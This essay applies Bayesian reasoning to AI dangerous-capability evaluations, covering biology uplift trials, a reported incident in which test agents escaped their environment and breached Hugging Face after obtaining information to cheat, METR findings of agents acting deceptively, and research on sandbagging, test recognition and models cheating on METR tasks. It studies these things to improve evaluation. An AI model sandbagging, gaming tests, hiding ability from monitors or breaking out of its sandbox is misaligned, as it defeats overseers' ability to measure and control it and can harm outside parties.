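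An agentic task tests whether a model can act on what it knows. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, each run once, but the hint results suggest that a low score here is poor evidence of ignorance. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a 100-task benchmark on interpreting raw experimental data, and an agent could plausibly do well on it and still choose experiments badly.

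A human uplift trial tests whether people achieve more with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks based on the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

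This was weak evidence that AI made no difference. The trial's planners had assumed completion rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with an interval that included no benefit.

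The main result should change people's views only a little. Nine people finished, four of whom had AI. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group. If it doubled the odds of success, about two thirds of the finishers should have had AI. The likelihood ratio favours "no difference" over "doubled odds" by a factor of only 2.4, and over "tripled odds", roughly the effect the planners had assumed, by about six.

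It would be a mistake to rank this 2.4 below the factor of nine from Kaur's failed campaign, because the two ratios compare different hypotheses. To compare a benchmark with a trial, an evaluator needs a hypothesis space that covers both the model's knowledge and what novices can do with it. The following likelihoods are illustrative:

| Hypothesis | High benchmark score | Trial shows a benefit |
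|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| It has the knowledge, but novices can't use it | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| It has the knowledge, and novices can use it | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The high score and the successful trial each favour the last row over the first by a factor of nine, so they are equivalent if only those two rows are considered. But the two results have different probabilities in the middle row. With equal priors, the probability that novices can use the model's knowledge is 47% after the high score and 82% after the successful trial. Making the benchmark longer doesn't help distinguish the last two rows, because its score has the same probability in both.

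SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers, from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, evaluations of the model alone, uplift studies, and actual incidents. This ranking is sensible for results that show a danger, but the order can change for reassuring results. In the table, a low benchmark score lowers the odds of the last row relative to the first by a factor of nine. An uplift trial that shows no benefit lowers them by a factor of only 1.7, because such a trial often misses a real effect.

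SecureBio makes a similar point in words. It values evaluations partly because they can rule out a capability if testers have elicited the model's best performance. It also warns that readers may take an uplift study's null result to mean "no risk" when the study couldn't have detected the risk.

A null trial also doesn't distinguish between the first two rows. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may struggle to recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions, and that some skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But the participants' conversations with the models suggest that the models were also partly responsible. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed these transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including recommending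 the wrong DNA fragments. A 2026 model recommended the correct ones, so the trial's result is less informative about newer models than about those its participants used.

Results can also seem to conflict when they concern different stages of the same work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because someone may write a feasible protocol and still fail to carry it out.

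A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, according to SecureBio, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions. SecureBio therefore wants to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model will help people in the laboratory. To find them, researchers would have to learn how often models that help novices reach a given score, and how often models that don't help reach it. That takes trials of several models. The trial by Hong and colleagues can't provide this on its own, because participants could switch between models from three companies, and new models became available during the study.

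### A test success and a real breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to CSIS, OpenAI's preliminary account was that the agents obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Suppose another agent breaks into a test network because its evaluators told it to. The two events may say nearly the same thing about what the agents can do, but only the breach shows an agent exceeding its instructions. An evaluator who wants to learn about both ability and disposition needs at least four hypotheses. These likelihoods, each for a single run, are again illustrative:

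| Hypothesis | Succeeds in an authorised test | Breaches a real company unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Able, and inclined to overstep | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Able, but not inclined | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Unable, but inclined | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Unable, and not inclined | 0.008 | 0.000008 |

With equal priors, the test result and the breach each raise the probability that the agent is able from 50% to 99%. The breach also raises the probability that the agent is inclined to overstep from 50% to 99%, while the test result leaves that probability at 50%.

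The agreement about ability depends on the prior. Someone who thought that able agents were always inclined to overstep, and unable agents never were, would use only the first and last rows. For her, the test would favour "able" by a factor of 100, and the breach would favour it by a factor of 10,000.

The breach is also harder to interpret because nobody designed it as an experiment. Its likelihood depends on how many chances the agents had. On the table's figures, an able agent with 1,000 independent runs is almost certain to commit at least one breach if it is inclined to overstep, and has a 55% chance of doing so if it isn't. "At least one breach in 1,000 runs" therefore favours inclination by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 100 for a breach in a single run. CSIS also cites a timeline in which, weeks before the attack, models in training had accidentally been given impossible tasks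 and had begun coordinating to cheat. Behaviour in that setting may not show how often the same agents would overstep elsewhere.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used benchmarks, open-ended challenges and information about how AI companies used their internal agents to judge what those agents could do. To judge whether the agents would attempt harmful actions, it relied more on real incidents and on cheating in its own tasks, and gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity or to artificial demonstrations. Giving these tests little weight makes sense if well-behaved and badly behaved agents act alike in them, because the likelihood ratio is then close to one.

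Disposition also covers more than one tendency. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. But it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent willing to break rules to finish a task might have attacked Hugging Face, and so might an agent that seeks power for its own sake. The breach is therefore strong evidence that at least one of these tendencies was present, but much weaker evidence about which one.

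The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask what motives drove such behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. The experts could then vary the task, the safeguards and what the agents stood to gain, and look for conditions in which the two kinds of agent would behave differently.

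## Concealed ability, weak elicitation and cheating

A model may fail a capability test because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, or because the testers gave it poor tools and instructions. An evaluator who leaves these possibilities out of her hypothesis space can mistake weak evidence that the model lacks the capability for strong evidence.

### A third hypothesis

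Suppose that a model is either incapable of some dangerous task, capable and trying, or capable but concealing its ability. An evaluator can choose between two tests. In the plain test, she simply gives the model the task. In the coached test, she first trains it briefly on a correct example, which makes concealment harder but also teaches some incapable models enough to pass. These are illustrative probabilities of a null result:

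| Hypothesis | Prior | Null result, plain test | Null result, coached test | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable | .6 | .96 | .80 | 1.2 |
| Capable and trying | .3 | .12 | .10 | 1.2 |
| Capable but concealing | .1 | .96 | .20 | 4.8 |

The null results are equivalent if the evaluator considers only the first two rows, because each favours "incapable" by a factor of 8. They are not equivalent once the third row is included. After the plain test, multiplying priors by likelihoods gives .576, .036 and .096, so the probability that the model is capable falls from .40 to .132/.708, or .19. After the coached test, the products are .48, .03 and .02, so the probability falls to .05/.53, or .09.

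Repeating the plain test wouldn't close the gap, because the test can't distinguish incapable models from concealing ones, so the odds stay at 6 to 1 in favor of incapable. The evaluator's probability that the model is capable can't fall below 1/7, or about 14%, however many null results she collects.

If she thinks concealment is very unlikely, the tests lead her to nearly the same probability that the model is capable. With priors of .60, .39 and .01, that probability is 8.9% after the plain test and 7.9% after the coached one.

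The coached test is better for clearing a model but worse for showing that it is dangerous, since a model may pass it only because of the coaching. With the original priors, passing the plain test raises the probability of a capable model to 92%, while passing the coached test raises it only to 74%.

### Weak elicitation

A model that tries its best can still fail if the testers set it up badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

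If ten such flaws were independent trials, testers with the first set-up would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. With the second set-up, counting only first attempts, the chance would be about 4 in a million. Both set-ups used the same model, so the difference in likelihood came entirely from elicitation.

An evaluator who doesn't know how good her set-up is can treat its detection rate as a nuisance parameter. Suppose that incapable models always fail, and that one evaluator knows her test detects 73% of capable models on each run. Another thinks there is an 80% chance that her set-up works well and detects 90%, and a 20% chance that it is nearly useless and detects 5%. Her average is also 73%. The following likelihood ratios are illustrative:

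| Null results in a row | Ratio for "incapable", rate known to be 73% | Ratio for "incapable", rate either 90% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 486,000 | 8.4 |

A single null result shifts both evaluators' odds equally, but ten do not. If the second evaluator started at even odds, she still gives the model an 11% chance of being capable after ten failures, because a useless set-up would explain all of them. It would take about 14 more failures to double her odds against the model being capable, so she would learn more by checking the set-up.

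### The assumptions evaluations need

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what evaluators must assume before they can treat a null result as a sign of safety. They must assume that they have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good proxies, meaning a model that can't do them can't do the dangerous task either, and that elicitation was adequate.

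These assumptions affect different parts of the Bayesian calculation. If nobody considered a particular route to harm, the set of hypotheses is incomplete. If a model can cause harm without being able to do the proxy task, a null result may be quite probable even from a dangerous model. Weak elicitation makes a null result more probable from a model that can do the proxy task.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse. Evaluators then need only elicit more ability from the model than an attacker could, and they can have access that attackers lack, such as to a version without safety training. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator has found. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions,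 and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

Their other paper also concludes that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. This is correct if setting a bound means proving it, but a null result can still be strong evidence when the detection rate is high and well measured. The harder problem they raise is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do, so they can't be sure of the detection rate.

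To infer from a positive result that a system has ability beyond the test, an evaluator has to make assumptions too, about how the system produces its answers. A program that only looked up the correct answer to each question in a test about biological weapons would get full marks but couldn't answer any other question. Real models don't work like this, but the example shows that a perfect score alone doesn't establish any broader ability.

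Suppose a knowledgeable model and a model that has memorised the answers each have a 90% chance of passing a published test. A pass then doesn't help the evaluator tell them apart. If the evaluator writes new questions, and the knowledgeable model still has a 90% chance of passing but the memorising model has only a 2% chance, a pass favours knowledge by a factor of 45. New questions don't help with the reverse problem, in which a model detects that it is being tested and answers like a less able one.

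### Experiments on sandbagging

Researchers usually study sandbagging by measuring what a model can do and then instructing it to do worse. The baseline is often the model's score on *MMLU*, a broad exam for language models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a version in which researchers recorded each model's score on this exam and then asked it to hit a lower target. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at hiding their ability.

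In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6% correctly when trying and 15.6% when told to underperform. With four options per question, random guessing should give about 25%, and would produce a score of 15.6% or lower in fewer than one in a billion tests. This is very strong evidence that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them.

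*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians use similar tests to find patients who fake memory loss. But the small language models it examined didn't score below chance. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that Llama-3-8B responded to the instruction to underperform by favouring a particular answer position, whatever the question. A model that does this scores about as well as a guesser if the correct answers are evenly spread across positions, so an evaluator who keeps only the total score discards the evidence of sandbagging, which is in the pattern of answers.

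These experiments show what models can do when someone tells them to underperform. They help estimate the probability of a null result if a model is concealing its ability, but not the prior probability of concealment.

Evaluators also need to know whether they would notice a model hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm the ability was still there. The other team had to find the two sandbagging models.

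The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right.

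Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the first team tried to make the task hard. In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. But the main round shows that an auditor's suspicion can provide almost no evidence, because honest models can look suspicious too.

Companies also search for sandbagging in their own tests. When assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an AI grader to look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous capability evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this approach depends on the model saying in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. If a grader found nothing in 1,000 transcripts, an evaluator could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% contained sandbagging the grader would recognise, but would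 still have to estimate how much sandbagging the grader would miss.

### A statistical test for sandbagging

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a likelihood-ratio test that needs only a model's sequence of scores. They simulate an agent that takes 50 tests, each scored from 0 for a totally safe response to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. If the agent's total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise, it may act freely for a further period. The agent's goal is to behave dangerously, so its best strategy is to hold back just enough to avoid being shut down.

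The researchers can calculate this strategy, so they know how probable each sequence of scores is from a strategic agent. They compare this with the probability of the same sequence from an incompetent agent, which always chooses the least dangerous action. They simulate 10,000 sequences of each kind to test how well the likelihood ratio distinguishes the two agents.

With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the strategic agent from the incompetent one almost perfectly. With a limit of 100 points and the prospect of 100 free steps afterwards, it was almost useless, because the strategic agent had to be so careful that its scores resembled the incompetent agent's. Another problem with the 100-point limit is that even the incompetent agent would reach it by chance about 55% of the time, given the paper's outcome probabilities.

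Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping an agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how long it might later act freely. Their results come only from simulations, and the test assumes that evaluators know exactly how a sandbagger would behave. In practice, "concealing" is a composite hypothesis that covers many strategies, each with its own likelihood. An agent that knew about the test might choose a strategy the test doesn't cover.

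### Models that recognise tests

A model that hides its ability only during tests has to recognise them. In the three-hypothesis example, let *r* be the probability that a concealing model recognises the plain test. If it tries normally whenever it doesn't, the probability of a null result is

$$P(\text{null} \mid \text{concealing}) = .96\,r + .12\,(1-r).$$

The original table assumed that *r* was 1. If *r* is .5, the probability of a null result from a concealing model falls to .54, and the probability that the model is capable after a null result is 14% instead of 19%.

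In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between .76 and .89, and within each closed-source family the newest model scored highest.

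These scores don't measure *r*, because recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one during a task. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, but they acknowledge that this assumes the models answer honestly, which hasn't been tested. A model that sandbags on capability tests might also sandbag on a test of whether it can recognise tests.

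The other common method is to count how often models mention a test in their reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare, and warns that the count is only a lower bound. Anthropic found them in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, therefore considered its own results less useful.

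It is less clear whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks in which they controlled simulated robots. Where reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of continuous-control episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. An obviously dangerous request might prompt both suspicion and caution, so this doesn't establish that suspicion made the model safer. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulated test, considered refusing, and went ahead anyway.

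Experiments that manipulate models' reasoning have given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one where adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another where this had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. An evaluator therefore can't assume every model that recognises a test will behave differently, or that none will.

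The same uncertainty affects claims that training has made a model safer. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. OpenAI said in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

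### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also exploit a test to get a higher score than they have earned. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

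METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes half the time. The answer depended on what to do with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
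| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

All three estimates come from the same recorded behaviour, so the scoring rule partly determines what counts as the observation. Each rule also implies something about how cheating relates to ability. Suppose a model that can reliably do a task solves it honestly in 50% of attempts, cheats in 40% and fails in 10%, while a model that can't reliably do the task solves it honestly in 5%, cheats in 40% and fails in 55%. Both models cheat equally often, so cheating should not change the odds that a model is able. An evaluator who mistakes cheating for an honest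 success multiplies those odds by 10, and one who mistakes it for an honest failure divides them by 5.5.

Discarding the attempt gives the right answer in this example only because both kinds of model cheat equally often. If unable models cheated twice as often as able ones, a cheating attempt would favour "unable" by a factor of two, and none of METR's three treatments would be right. An evaluator can record cheating as a separate outcome and estimate how often each kind of model cheats. Until she has those estimates, two teams that use different scoring rules may report the same time horizon for models that behaved quite differently.

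METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests more on the trend than on METR's own measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, so its content may have been filtered, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

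METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and might also catch something worse. But overt misconduct is easier to catch than concealed misconduct, so this gives only a rough idea of how often monitoring would detect a model that was trying to hide what it was doing. METR recognises this, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

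### Positive controls

An evaluator can measure her test's detection rate by running it on positive controls, which are models she already knows are capable. This estimates the second row of the original table, the probability of a null result from a model that is capable and trying. If the test detects all 23 controls, and she starts with a uniform prior for its miss rate, she can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 12%.

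That figure applies to models like the controls. A new model may need different prompts or tools, and no positive control exists for an ability that no model has yet shown. The third row also remains unknown, because ordinary controls aren't trying to fail.

Password-locked models, like those in the auditing game, can serve as controls for concealment. Taylor and colleagues warn that these models may be easier to unlock than a model whose sandbagging arises from its own goals. But a model that reasons openly about its strategy might be easier to catch than one trained to underperform without such reasoning.

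A model can also serve as its own control. *Propensities Please* (2026) takes questions the model has already answered correctly and asks them with and without a note presenting them as part of a dangerous capability evaluation. If the model does worse with the note, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The comparison can't detect abilities that the model hides under both conditions, because questions testing those abilities would never enter the set.

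### Stronger elicitation

Training a model on one correct solution to a task from the test was the most effective technique in the auditing game. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. In the original table, a method like this lowers the probability that a concealing model gives a null result, as the coached test did by reducing that probability from .96 to .20.

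Two successes don't show that the method is reliable, because with a uniform prior they leave a 5% chance that it works on fewer than 37% of such models. Training also improved some honest models, in two cases by 10 percentage points, so a rise in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Training raised one sandbagger's score on a hacking test by 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging but are more cautious about using it for detection.

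The method needs correct solutions to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply these for abilities beyond those of human experts, such as finding a kind of security flaw that people don't yet know about. Even if training succeeds on familiar tasks, we don't know how often the method would detect those abilities.

Refusals are easier to account for than other causes of poor performance. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, using both the fully trained model, which refused, and a "helpful-only" version. The helpful-only version was still well below the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously. Refusal is therefore a poor explanation for the result, but sandbagging or weak tools could still explain it.

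### Evidence from model internals

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look there for signs of concealment that don't appear in its answers. They often use a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on those activations. The probe's output is a second observation alongside the test score, with its own probability under each hypothesis.

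Suppose a probe raises an alarm for 60% of concealing models and 10% of others, and that its errors are independent of the test result. After a null result on the plain test, the evaluator gave the model a 19% chance of being capable. That probability falls to 12% if the probe raises no alarm and rises to 52% if it does. If the probe's false-alarm rate is actually 30%, an alarm raises the probability only to 28%.

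Nobody yet knows these rates for a new model. In the auditing game, probes correctly gave high readings for one sandbagger across many tasks. For the other sandbagger, the final-layer probe gave no higher readings when the model was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. Probes also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust the correct high readings enough to act on them.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of .816. It classified most prompts in three of four deception datasets as tests. Such a probe may show that a model represents the difference between test and real prompts, but not that the model would use this knowledge to hide an ability.

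The researchers also tried changing the model's internal activity to stop it sandbagging. The best intervention recovered only 25% of the lost accuracy, which would bring the score to about 26%, roughly the same as guessing. Intervening on a feature associated with Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have found the mechanism behind the sandbagging. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. However, this model had been instructed to underperform, and one that hid its ability without being told to might not respond the same way.
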